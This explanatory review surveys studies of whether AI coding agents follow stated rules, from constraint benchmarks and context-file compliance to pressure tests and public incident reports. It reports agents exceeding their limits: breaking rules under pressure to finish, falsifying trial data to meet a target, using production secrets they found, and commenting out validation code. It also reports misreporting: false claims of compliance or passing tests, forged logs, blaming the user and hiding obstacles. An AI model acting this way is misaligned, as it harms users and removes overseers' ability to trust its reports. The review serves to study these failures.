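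The combinations gave 80 tasks, and agents attempted each three times. To save money, the researchers ran three of the models on only 16 tasks. A run's score was the share of the 291 checks it passed, or zero if it broke any rule in its prompt. The table shows average scores for four of the setups.

| Harness and model | Framework only | One rule | Two rules | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
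| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |

Eight setups scored above 50% when the prompt named only a framework. Their scores fell by an average of 30 percentage points when the prompt included all three rules. Few of the resulting applications were fully correct. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 passed 78.6% of the checks, but only one of its 12 runs passed every check and followed every rule.

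The kind of rule mattered more than the number of rules. Dente and colleagues compared tasks that were identical except for one rule. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the score by 19.3 points on average, requiring SQLite by 14.3, and requiring the layered architecture by 9.1. Requiring an ORM made almost no difference, and GPT-5.2 did better with it, perhaps because the rule made clear how the application should handle its data.

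A database rule also makes the job bigger. Without the rule, an agent can choose simpler storage, presumably even the program's own memory. So the 30-point loss may come from the extra work as much as from the difficulty of keeping several rules in mind. Testing for that difficulty alone would require many rules that each add little work.

The framework mattered about as much as the rules. Three models averaged 51.4% with Express and 49.3% with Flask, two minimal frameworks, but 24.2% with FastAPI, which handles more automatically. Ong and Vikati's agents did better with FastAPI than with Next.js, so a framework's built-in conventions can help with some tasks and hinder others.

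### Broken software more than broken rules

In "constraint decay," agents' scores fall as requirements accumulate, mostly because their software fails its tests rather than because they break the rules. Dente and colleagues also calculated every score without the penalty for breaking a rule. No score changed by more than 2.7 points, and the average loss shrank only from about 30 points to 28. The agents had mostly used the required database and layers.

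To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the failed runs of two models. In about 71% of them, the server started but behaved incorrectly. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, nearly half of these errors involved the database, such as a query that returned the wrong rows. Most of these failures seem to come from limited ability. GPT-5.2 attributed only 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failed runs to a broken rule, and none of MiniMax-M2.5's 28.

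The true rate of violations is probably higher, because each failed run received one label, and a run with both a broken rule and a faulty query might count only as a faulty query. With all three rules in force, Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands scored 30.0% without the penalty and 27.6% with it. This suggests that roughly 8% of the runs broke a rule, if those runs passed about as many checks as the others.

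The pattern-matching programs that checked the rules were also lenient. The architecture checker passed code with only three of the four required layers. The ORM checker passed any code that imported the right library, so an agent could import it and still write raw database commands. Dente and colleagues point out that missed violations can only make the decline look smaller than it is. But the missed violations also make the study a poor measure of how often agents disobey.

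*When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) offers a more direct count from newer models. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra a prompt that spelled out six rules about what data a database may hold, then asked for a single command that had to respect one of them. Each model wrote five commands per rule, for 60 in total. Four contained no safeguard at all. The other 56 contained some kind of safeguard, so inability is an unlikely explanation for the four.

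### Many rules in one request

In Dente and colleagues' study, agents mostly followed the rules but broke the software. In *ANCHOR*, by contrast, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that agents completed their tasks about as often with added rules as without them, but violated many of those rules.

ANCHOR has 358 tasks based on real GitHub issues in 23 repositories. Each task comes with an average of about eight rules, for a total of 2,836. A language model wrote the rules using 78 types that the researchers had identified in real developers' instructions. A typical list might tell the agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it, edit files in only one folder, add a test and report which commands it ran.

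Another 600 checks cover the relations between rules. Some rules must be followed together, some in a certain order, and some take priority over others when they conflict. Simple programs and a language-model judge check the code changes and the session record.

The researchers tested 19 combinations of harness and model. Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, an open-source harness, did best. It kept 70.1% of the single rules and satisfied 63.7% of the relations, but it passed every check on only 19.0% of tasks. Its task completion rate fell from 45.3% without the rules to 43.6% with them, but across the 14 combinations in the main comparison, the rate was an average of 0.7 percentage points higher with the rules.

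The different kinds of rule probably explain much of the contrast with Dente and colleagues' results. An agent can fix the bug without following a rule about reporting or the order of work, and following such a rule doesn't require building a database layer. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a stable completion rate doesn't show that the rules were easy to combine with the task, because an agent can complete the task while ignoring the rules.

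### Why so few tasks are perfect

Suppose an agent keeps each rule with probability *p*, and keeping one rule doesn't affect its chance of keeping another. Its chance of keeping all *n* rules is

$$p^n$$

which falls quickly as the list grows.

| Chance of keeping each rule | All of 3 rules | All of 10 rules | All of 25 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 7% |
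| 95% | 86% | 60% | 28% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 78% |

The invoice endpoint has three rules. At 90% per rule, more than a quarter of the finished endpoints would break at least one.

ANCHOR has about ten checks per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69.0% of all checks. If its failures were independent, it would pass every check on about 3% of tasks. It actually did so on 19.0%, partly because its failures were concentrated in some tasks. The checks also overlap, since a check on the relation between two rules usually fails when one of the rules does.

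The 19.0% figure is still a harsh measure of whether a developer would accept the work. Leaving one line out of a report counts as much as breaking a public interface. A task also can't count as perfect when two rules conflict and the agent correctly gives up the less important one.

Some of the rules were also unreasonable. Five engineers reviewed the rules for 50 tasks and judged 94% of them feasible. If the other 6% were spread randomly, nearly four in ten tasks would include a rule that the agent couldn't follow or that kept it from finishing the task. These problems affect the 70.1% for single rules less.

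### Which rules agents break

In ANCHOR, agents followed rules about security and dangerous operations more often than any other kind except rules about dependencies. Across the 14 main combinations, they followed an average of 68.7% of the security rules, 72.4% of the dependency rules and 41.0% of the reporting rules.

However, the security category has only 49 rules, and many of its checks are for forbidden commands or exposed credentials. An agent can pass such checks by doing nothing unusual, so the result is weak evidence of how well agents meet requirements such as the owner check, where they have to add something.

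Agents satisfied 46.7% of rules about order, the hardest relation, compared with 58.1% of those that required two rules to hold together and 64.0% of those about priority. They often did both steps but in the wrong order, for instance by fixing a bug before reproducing it. The judge agreed less with human reviewers on order and priority than on simpler rules, so some of the apparent failures may be judging errors.

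Zhu and colleagues had a language model label the likely cause of 20,726 failures. It attributed 38.2% to the agent not noticing the rule, 21.9% to the agent giving it a lower priority and only 5.2% to a lack of ability. If these labels are right, agents failed far more often because they missed or deprioritized a rule than because they couldn't follow it. But the labels were based on the text of the rule and the judge's reasoning, which can't show what the agent noticed.

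Differences between harnesses are better evidence that ability wasn't the main problem, at least for some models. GPT-5.4-Mini passed 58.5% of the checks in the OpenCode harness and 30.8% in Cline, on the same tasks with the same rules. It was evidently able to follow many of the rules it broke in Cline, although the study ran each task only once for each combination of model and harness.

Models also break rules more often when the rules conflict with their usual approach. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models six technical rules per task. They followed conventional rules at least 99% of the time but broke rules against their usual approach much more often, especially rules about styling web pages. Writing the rules as full sentences or as short tags such as "NO_TW" (no Tailwind, a styling tool) made no detectable difference. The models also overestimated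 their own compliance. Some stated a rule correctly in their plan and then broke it in the code.

### Standing rules in context files

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories, 26.3% of which contained instructions for agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2% of the sets of instructions it examined. The rules were most often about code conventions, building the software or how the agent should work.

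To find out whether agents follow such rules in practice, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared context files with the code that agents later wrote. They collected 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 repositories, and matched each commit with the version of the context file in force at the time. They then measured compliance in three steps:

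1. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files, about 24 per file. The researchers kept the 6,552 that were clear and that someone could check by looking at the changed files. This excluded rules such as "run the linter", which leave no trace in the code.
2. Another model wrote several small checking programs for each rule, along with examples of code that followed or broke it. The researchers accepted a program if it handled at least two of the examples correctly and another program largely agreed with it. This left 4,123 rules.
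3. They ran each program on the commits that touched the relevant types of file. Only 2,053 rules had any such commits.

On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but they followed most rules either every time (54.4%) or never (37.3%). They followed the other 8.3% in some commits but not others.

Some of this split comes from small samples. Half of the rules had three or fewer relevant commits, and a quarter had only one, which means a rate of either 0% or 100%. But among rules with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one of the two extremes.

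Errors in the checking programs could also create such a split. A manual review of 94 programs found that only 71.3% checked their rule correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file as the rule itself. If a file illustrates a naming convention with `user_service.py`, a faulty program might reject every commit that doesn't contain a file with exactly that name. Other programs reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check. Both mistakes give the same verdict on commit after commit, so agents may have followed some of the rules classified as "never followed".

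The programs also received whole files from before and after each commit, without a list of the changed lines, so they could count a violation that was already in the file against the agent. Commits don't show whether the agent read the context file, although these harnesses normally load it automatically.

The study provides little evidence about security. Only 18 security rules passed all three steps, and average compliance with them was 58.6%. Security rules were among the hardest to turn into working checks, so those 18 may not be typical.

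Controlled experiments give clearer evidence that context files influence agents. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used tools named in a context file far more often than tools it didn't name. The layout of the file seems to matter less. McMillan found that it made no difference to how well agents followed instructions, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*

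### Rules that agents have to find

Some rules are in files that the harness doesn't load. For example, many open-source projects put their rules about AI-generated contributions in a contributor guide or pull request template. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents find these rules and whether they follow the ones they find.

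Four agents were asked to fix 106 issues from 49 projects and describe each fix. Each task tested one of four types of project rule: a ban on AI contributions, a requirement to disclose the use of AI, a requirement to run certain checks, or a step reserved for a human.

In 347 runs where the harness didn't load the rule automatically, agents opened the file containing it only 12 times. In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent had never opened the file. A rule in an unopened file doesn't count as stated, so those 242 violations show that agents failed to look for rules, not that they chose to ignore them.

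Yang and colleagues then made the rules progressively harder to miss. In one version, they added a sentence to AGENTS.md saying that contributions must comply with the project's AI policy. In another, they quoted the rule itself in that file. Finally, when an agent had broken a rule in the original version, they told it which rule and asked it to correct its work. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents.

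| Rule | Original project | Reminder | Rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Don't contribute AI-written code | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Not measured | Not measured | 0–33% |

Quoting the rule considerably improved disclosure by three of the four agents. For those three, much of the problem had been that they never saw the rule.

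GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 1 of 25 runs in the original project and in only 2 of 26 when AGENTS.md quoted the rule. After feedback, it ran them in all 27 runs where it had broken the rule. This is one of the clearest examples of an agent dropping a requirement, because it had the rule in its prompt and was able to follow it, but usually didn't until someone pointed out the omission.

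When required to disclose AI use, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude. Yang and colleagues counted these false disclosures as violations, which is why feedback raised GPT-5.3-Codex's disclosure rate only to 55%.

The bans are harder to interpret because the user had asked for a fix, and a user's request takes precedence over AGENTS.md. An agent that contributes despite the ban is therefore arguably following its instructions. Feedback removed this ambiguity with a message that quoted the ban and asked the agent to withdraw its contribution. GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of 30 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 of 30.

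Each figure for checks, disclosure or bans before feedback is based on only about 25 to 30 runs. Only runs that had broken the rule received feedback, so several of the figures after feedback are based on fewer than 20. The figures for leaving a step to a human are based on 9 or 10. None of the rules concerns code security, but agents may well overlook a security policy in a project document for the same reason.

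### Requirements in project documents

Even when an agent has the right document, it may follow only part of it. For *Good Tech, Messy Spec*, Veit (2026) built 17 small security tasks in which the request describes a bug and the project's documents contain further requirements. Visible tests cover the bug, and hidden tests cover those requirements. Veit put the documents in the prompt and asked for the edits in a single answer, so the models didn't have to search for anything.

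In one task, a project management service had a bug that let customers see other companies' projects. An authorization document also required the fixed service to answer "not found" when someone requested another company's project, and to let each role change only certain fields. For instance, only administrators could change a project's billing code.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 attempted this task four times each. In all eight runs, they fixed the leak and returned "not found" but left out the restrictions on fields. Both requirements came from the same document. When Veit removed the project's documents, Sonnet no longer returned "not found" correctly. The models had evidently used the document, so a failure to find it can't explain the missing restrictions.

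Veit concludes that the models didn't recognize the requirement, but the code alone can't show whether they overlooked it or decided against it. The documents may also have been unclear, since a junior developer who did the same task noticed a contradiction between two of them. He added the field restrictions but failed the hidden test, because his service silently ignored forbidden changes and the test required an error.

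In another task, the developer asked for all of a user's data to be deleted, but the policies required the service to keep financial records with the user's name removed. In all four runs, Claude Sonnet 4 cited the policies, which shows it had read them, but deleted the records anyway. Claude Opus 4 kept the records in two of three runs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 kept them in both of its runs.

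Veit found such conflicts in the hardest tasks, where a requirement limits what the request asks for. Both Claude 4 models passed seven of the 17 tasks every time. The models are now old, and with two to four runs per model and task, the results are more useful as examples than as estimates of failure rates.

### Following a rule too strictly

Adding rules to a context file can also make working software worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, wrote a 278-word file of security and coding rules and tested it with Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. The agents made a series of changes to small applications for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control, with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length.

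The rules file had no measurable security benefit because even the code written without it had no confirmed vulnerabilities. Automated checkers raised 31 alerts across all the code, and Dhuri judged every one a false alarm. The tasks were small and the models were recent, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the same rules might help on harder tasks.

Three of the agents passed about as many hidden feature tests with the rules as without them, but Codex's pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. A rule about idempotency keys caused the drop. These are codes that a caller attaches to a request so that the server can recognize a repeat and avoid, say, charging a customer twice. The file required a key for any operation that a caller might retry, and gave payments as an example. It also required agents to implement "exactly what each task asks" and to choose the strictest reading of any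 ambiguous requirement.

Codex required the key for operations that the task hadn't mentioned. The hidden tests didn't send a key, so the application rejected their requests. The other agents prioritized the task. Dhuri calls Codex's reading defensible, and disobedience is a hard label to apply, since Codex followed a written rule more strictly than its author intended. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although more than half of the hidden tests failed. The tests Codex had written did pass, because they followed its reading of the rule.

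Dhuri also tested whether agents would cross explicit boundaries by, for example, using a forbidden address or a destructive administrator function. They rarely tried to, doing so in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. A filter blocked forbidden requests in these runs. Because of a script error, Dhuri never ran either version without the filter, so he couldn't compare what agents would do with nothing stopping them.

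One result suggests that the file did restrain an agent. In all five runs of one test without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. With the file, it tried to do so in only one of five runs, and the filter blocked the request. Five runs are too few to be sure that the file made the difference.

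## When a stated rule stands in the way of finishing

In many of the failures described so far, the agent may have overlooked the rule or been unable to follow it. In a direct conflict, the agent has identified the rule, but following it would make the task slower or impossible. Suppose the agent building the invoice endpoint lacks permission to create the restricted database account. It can break the rule and finish the endpoint with the admin connection, or stop and tell the developer that it needs the permission.

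An experiment on conflicts between a rule and finishing the task has to show that the agent read the rule, usually from the session log. The task has to include a working shortcut that breaks the rule, because compliance isn't evidence that the agent honors the rule if it had no way to break it. The experiment also needs a comparison in which the agent does the same task without pressure to break the rule. If the agent breaks the rule just as often there, the pressure isn't the cause. A version of the task without the rule is also useful, since it shows whether the agent could have finished the work.

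### Comments that argue against the rule

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comments in the code could persuade an agent to break a rule. The agent worked in the OpenCode harness on three small repositories. The rule was in AGENTS.md, which OpenCode adds to the system prompt. The file repeated the rule with examples for each part of the program, so the agent could hardly have missed it. In each run, the agent received 12 coding requests in random order, and each request forced a choice between following and breaking the rule.

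Every repository had two versions of AGENTS.md with opposite rules.

| Repository | Protective rule | Opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics | Anonymize all user records | Send raw records, which a data agreement allows |
| Authentication | Keep the passwords of test accounts out of the code | Write those passwords into the code |
| Payments | Recheck the user's login token before every sensitive operation | Rely on an earlier check to save time |

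In half of the experiments, the code contained comments with arguments against the requirement in AGENTS.md. Some read like a colleague's tip about slow function calls, and others like a legal notice warning of fines. The other half had no such comments and served as the control. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each did every experiment ten times. A program searched the new code for signs of a violation, and a language-model judge separately looked for clearly intentional violations.

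GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 mostly followed rules that protected privacy or security, even when comments argued against them. They were much more likely to break rules that required less protection. When AGENTS.md required raw user records, GPT-5 mini broke the rule almost every time with opposing comments and never without them. When AGENTS.md told it to skip token checks and comments argued for security, its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth request. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke the token-check rule, but comments led it to anonymize records and leave out passwords against its instructions.

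Grok Code Fast 1 violated a privacy requirement. AGENTS.md required it to anonymize every record, with no exceptions, but comments contained the argument that complete records would make better training data. In some runs, it acknowledged the rule, sent the full records anyway and told the user it had done so.

Two of the three models broke an explicit instruction in order to write safer code, which complicates the claim that agents sacrifice security for convenience. A developer who asked for passwords in the source code may be better off with an agent that leaves them out, but a company with a valid agreement to process raw data gets records it can't use. In both cases the agent disregarded a rule, so secure code doesn't prove that an agent follows instructions. Saebo and colleagues also warn that someone able to edit the repository could invent security concerns to steer an agent away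 from legitimate instructions.

The experiment provides less evidence about shortcuts, because breaking the rule usually saved no work. One setting controls whether a record is anonymized before it is sent, and the software runs either way. Some violations may also not have been disobedience. In a real project, a notice from the legal department might be newer than AGENTS.md and override it. Asking the developer would often be sensible, but the researchers designed each choice to have only two outcomes and left refusals out of the count.

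Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that the codebases were small and the choices somewhat contrived. The automated search could also mistake an error for a decision. Even without comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly left out passwords that AGENTS.md required, but the judge found no sign of intent. All three models are also small and date from 2025.

### When keeping the rule means stopping short

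*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios set in seven fictional organizations, such as a payments company and a hospital system. In every scenario, the agent can fully complete the user's request only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures and has only one. Everyone who could approve an exception is away, and the agent has no way to contact them. The best it can do is finish part of the work, then stop and report.

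The researchers varied where the agent encountered the rule. In one version, the user stated it in the request. In another, it appeared only in an internal document that the task referred to. A third version had no rule and allowed the action the rule prohibited, to check that the agents could do the work.

They also ran each task that had a rule with and without what they call persistence. With persistence, the prompt told the agent to keep working until the task was complete. If the agent stopped early, the harness sent a message telling it to continue, up to six times. Each message said it came from the software, not the user.

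The table shows how often 12 open models broke the rule. Each figure covers 194 tasks.

| Model | Document rule | Document rule, persistence | User's rule | User's rule, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59.8% | 82.0% | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.9% | 79.9% | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.3% | 76.3% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
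| Gemma 4 12B | 50.0% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 6.2% | 13.9% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.6% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 32.2% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Under persistence, agents broke rules from documents about five times as often as rules from the user. Six models broke document rules in at least half of the tasks even without persistence, while GLM 5.3 almost never did. A model given an impossible task can therefore still follow the rules.

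Agents had usually seen the document rules they broke. In 98.3% of these violations under persistence, the text of the rule had appeared in the session before the agent first used one of the organization's work tools. A language-model judge reviewed a sample and found that the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of 98 cases. In Yang and colleagues' study, agents broke project rules mostly because they never opened the file. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that getting an agent to open the file is not enough to make it follow the rules, at least for some models.

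Agents may break the rule because they treat the user's request as more important than the document. That would often be correct for a context file, which an explicit request can override, but the user in these tasks had no authority to waive the rule. Under persistence, the judge found that agents cited the user's goal in 83% of the runs where they violated the rule. Without persistence, agents cited the rule or the missing approval in 88% of the runs where they stopped.

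Gemma 4 12B handled a research grant payment differently depending on where the rule requiring a second signature was stated. When a document stated the rule, the model stopped twice, and the harness told it to continue each time. It then noted that an alternative payment option was meant for a different situation, but used it anyway. When the user stated the rule, the model refused to pay through all six messages.

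The judge reviewed 178 violations. In the most common pattern, with 52 cases, the normal route was blocked and the agent used an emergency option even though the situation didn't meet the conditions for it. In 37 cases, the agent broke the rule by accident or while trying out a command, and these look more like mistakes than decisions.

The instruction to finish seems to matter more than the repeated messages. When a model broke a rule only under persistence, half of the violations happened before the harness sent any message. When the harness gave the agent another turn without telling it to continue, the violation rate barely changed for nearly every model.

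In the scenarios most relevant to software security, where the agent could finish by turning off or loosening a security control, rules in the user's request were far more effective than rules in a document. Agents broke document rules in 21.5% of runs without persistence and 37.2% with it, compared with 0.0% and 0.3% for the user's rules. Agents may have been cautious about these actions anyway, since they took them in only 67.3% of runs when no rule prohibited them.

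Unfinished-Bench meets all the conditions for a test of direct conflict, but its tasks are office and operations work rather than coding. Lee and colleagues used one harness and no proprietary models.

Lee and colleagues describe an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face in which agents trained to be persistent increasingly went out of bounds on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authorization. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a test modeled on a known incident may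 not reveal how the model behaves in other conflicts.

### Performance targets

Pressure can also come from a performance target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which the system prompt sets ethical, legal or safety rules and the user's request includes a target. The agent works with files and commands, but the tasks are mostly business and research work, and nearly half concern healthcare.

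In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial that needs 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 qualify, and the system prompt forbids recruiting anyone who doesn't meet the medical criteria. MiniMax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that 25 test results just above the limit were data entry errors, and changed them.

Each scenario has one version that presents the target as desirable and another that requires it. Four language models judged the sessions and counted intentional violations.

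| Model | Target stated | Target demanded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
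| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

Most models broke the rules somewhat more often when the request demanded that they meet the target than when it only described the target as desirable, but several broke them about as often in both cases. Because both versions include a target, the benchmark can't show how often the same agents would break the rules without one.

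Newer models did not reliably have lower violation rates. The rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. Most of the other changes between generations were too small to distinguish from chance.

Li and colleagues also had each model judge its own sessions afterward. The models that had broken rules called between 60.9% and 95.7% of their own violations unethical, so ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain most of the violations. However, asking a model to judge a session draws its attention to ethics. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' agents could identify flaws in their code when asked.

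Models often broke rules in the system prompt, even though it normally ranks above the user's request. Only the two gpt-oss models appear in both benchmarks. With persistence, gpt-oss-120b broke 15.5% of the user's rules in Unfinished-Bench and 36.2% of the system prompt's rules in ODCV-Bench. This doesn't show that a system prompt is a worse place for a rule than the request, because the tasks were different and some ODCV-Bench rules are broader, such as following ethical guidelines, whereas the users in Unfinished-Bench said exactly what to leave alone.

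Small changes in a scenario can greatly affect how often agents break rules. In two nearly identical tasks, agents checked whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and wrote a report. They broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose, and are weak evidence of how often a coding agent would skip an owner check to meet a deadline.

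### Urgent wording

Developers under deadline pressure may write prompts that sound urgent. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether urgency affects the code. The study gave five older OpenAI models 164 short Python problems and varied the urgency of the prompt, the required output format and the role the model was told to play. The most urgent version described an outage and threatened job losses.

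Urgency did not make the code worse on average. For the four models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, the most urgent wording raised the average pass rate by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. Some combinations of prompt additions did worse than their separate effects would predict. When the prompt combined moderate urgency, an expert role and the JSON data format, GPT-4o-mini passed 73.2% of the problems, compared with the 85.4% predicted by adding up the separate effects. It passed almost the same share, 73.8%, with none of these additions, so the combination mainly cancelled out the gains each addition had brought alone.

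The study measured whether the code worked, not whether the model followed a rule. The only rule was the output format, and the researchers recovered the code even from badly formatted answers, so the study doesn't show whether urgency makes agents drop security requirements. The closest evidence comes from Unfinished-Bench, where a request to finish the task increased violations, though the request mentioned no deadline.

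### Safeguards removed to clear an error

In some public incident reports, an agent got past an error by removing a safeguard. In one that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, a developer asked an agent to fix mismatched data types. The agent commented out the validation code that was causing the errors and left notes to fix it later. This removed the errors but left the data unchecked. The agent eventually described this as "taking shortcuts by commenting out code".

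Al Hasan and Biswas classified 13 of their 547 incidents as evasive repairs, in which the agent hid an error or a failing test instead of fixing the cause. They attributed 122 incidents at least partly to the agent pursuing a visible sign of success, such as a program that compiles, but issue reports rarely contain enough of the session to confirm such a cause.

In another incident, a developer asked an agent to find out why an endpoint was returning an authorization error. The agent could have asked for a test credential. Instead, it searched the developer's computer for credentials, found production secrets and used them in a request, which exposed them in an outside service's logs.

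These cases show how an agent can remove or get around a safeguard to make an error go away, but they don't show that the developer had stated a rule against it. A developer who asks for a type error to be fixed presumably wants to keep the validation, but may not think to say so. Under the definitions used here, keeping the validation is then an unstated requirement, even though few developers would accept losing it.

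An online catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has a stricter criterion for inclusion. It lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its authority and also used some form of deception. Like the issue reports, the catalogue can't show how common such behavior is.

### Whether agents report what they skipped

A broken rule does less harm if the agent says so. Lee and colleagues had their judge compare the agent's final report with what it had done in 178 violations. All of them came from tasks where the model had kept the rule without persistence and broken it with persistence. The totals across all models were:

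| Final report | Number of violations |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed that the agent had kept the rule | 60 |
| Described the action without saying that it broke a rule | 49 |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation without justifying it | 24 |
| Left the action out | 2 |

Only 67 of the 178 reports (38%) disclosed the violation. Models that broke more rules tended to disclose less. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of its 20 reports, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of its 10.

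False reports also appear in the public incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 86 incidents in which the agent claimed, without evidence, to have done or investigated something, and 53 in which it forged evidence such as a log. One agent presented its code as production-ready although it had introduced 16 serious SQL injection flaws. In another case, a user told an agent to keep the existing design of a program's data collection. The agent rewrote it, and the program crashed. The agent then invented a history of changes to explain the crash, and later wrote that it had "tried to blame the user".

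An agent can also leave out a problem without saying anything false. OpenAI tested this in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

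Although a missing file doesn't itself break a rule, the same failure to mention a problem would hide an unmet requirement. If the agent couldn't create the restricted database account and didn't mention it, the developer would probably assume the account existed. OpenAI says instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Developers who use the same models in another harness may not benefit unless they add similar instructions.

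OpenAI's results show that a model can take fewer improper actions and still be worse at reporting obstacles, so developers have reason to check its final message against the session log.

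## How stated requirements fade or disappear in long sessions

In a long session, after a developer states a rule, the agent may do hours of other work before writing the code the rule applies to. Drift is a fall in compliance with a stated requirement as a session goes on, and it can happen in two ways. The rule may fade, meaning the model still receives it but follows it less. Or the rule may disappear because the harness replaced that part of the conversation with a summary that omits it.

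A coding agent can break a rule that has been dropped from its prompt or one that is still there, and the resulting code can look the same. Restating the rule supplies missing information in the first case but may achieve little in the second. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs the exact prompt the model received when it wrote the code. A transcript of the whole session isn't enough, because it includes messages that were no longer in that prompt.

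### How a summary removes a rule

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The window is 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and a million for Claude Opus 4.6. The harness sends the whole record with every call, so each file the agent reads and each test it runs takes up more of the window. Before the window is full, the harness replaces the record with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses typically do this when the window is 90–95% full.

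Suppose the developer of the invoice endpoint typed the owner-only rule into the first message of a long session:

1. The agent builds the download endpoint with an owner check, then works on other parts of the billing pages until the window is nearly full.
2. The harness asks the model to summarize the work so far.
3. The harness starts a new context that contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
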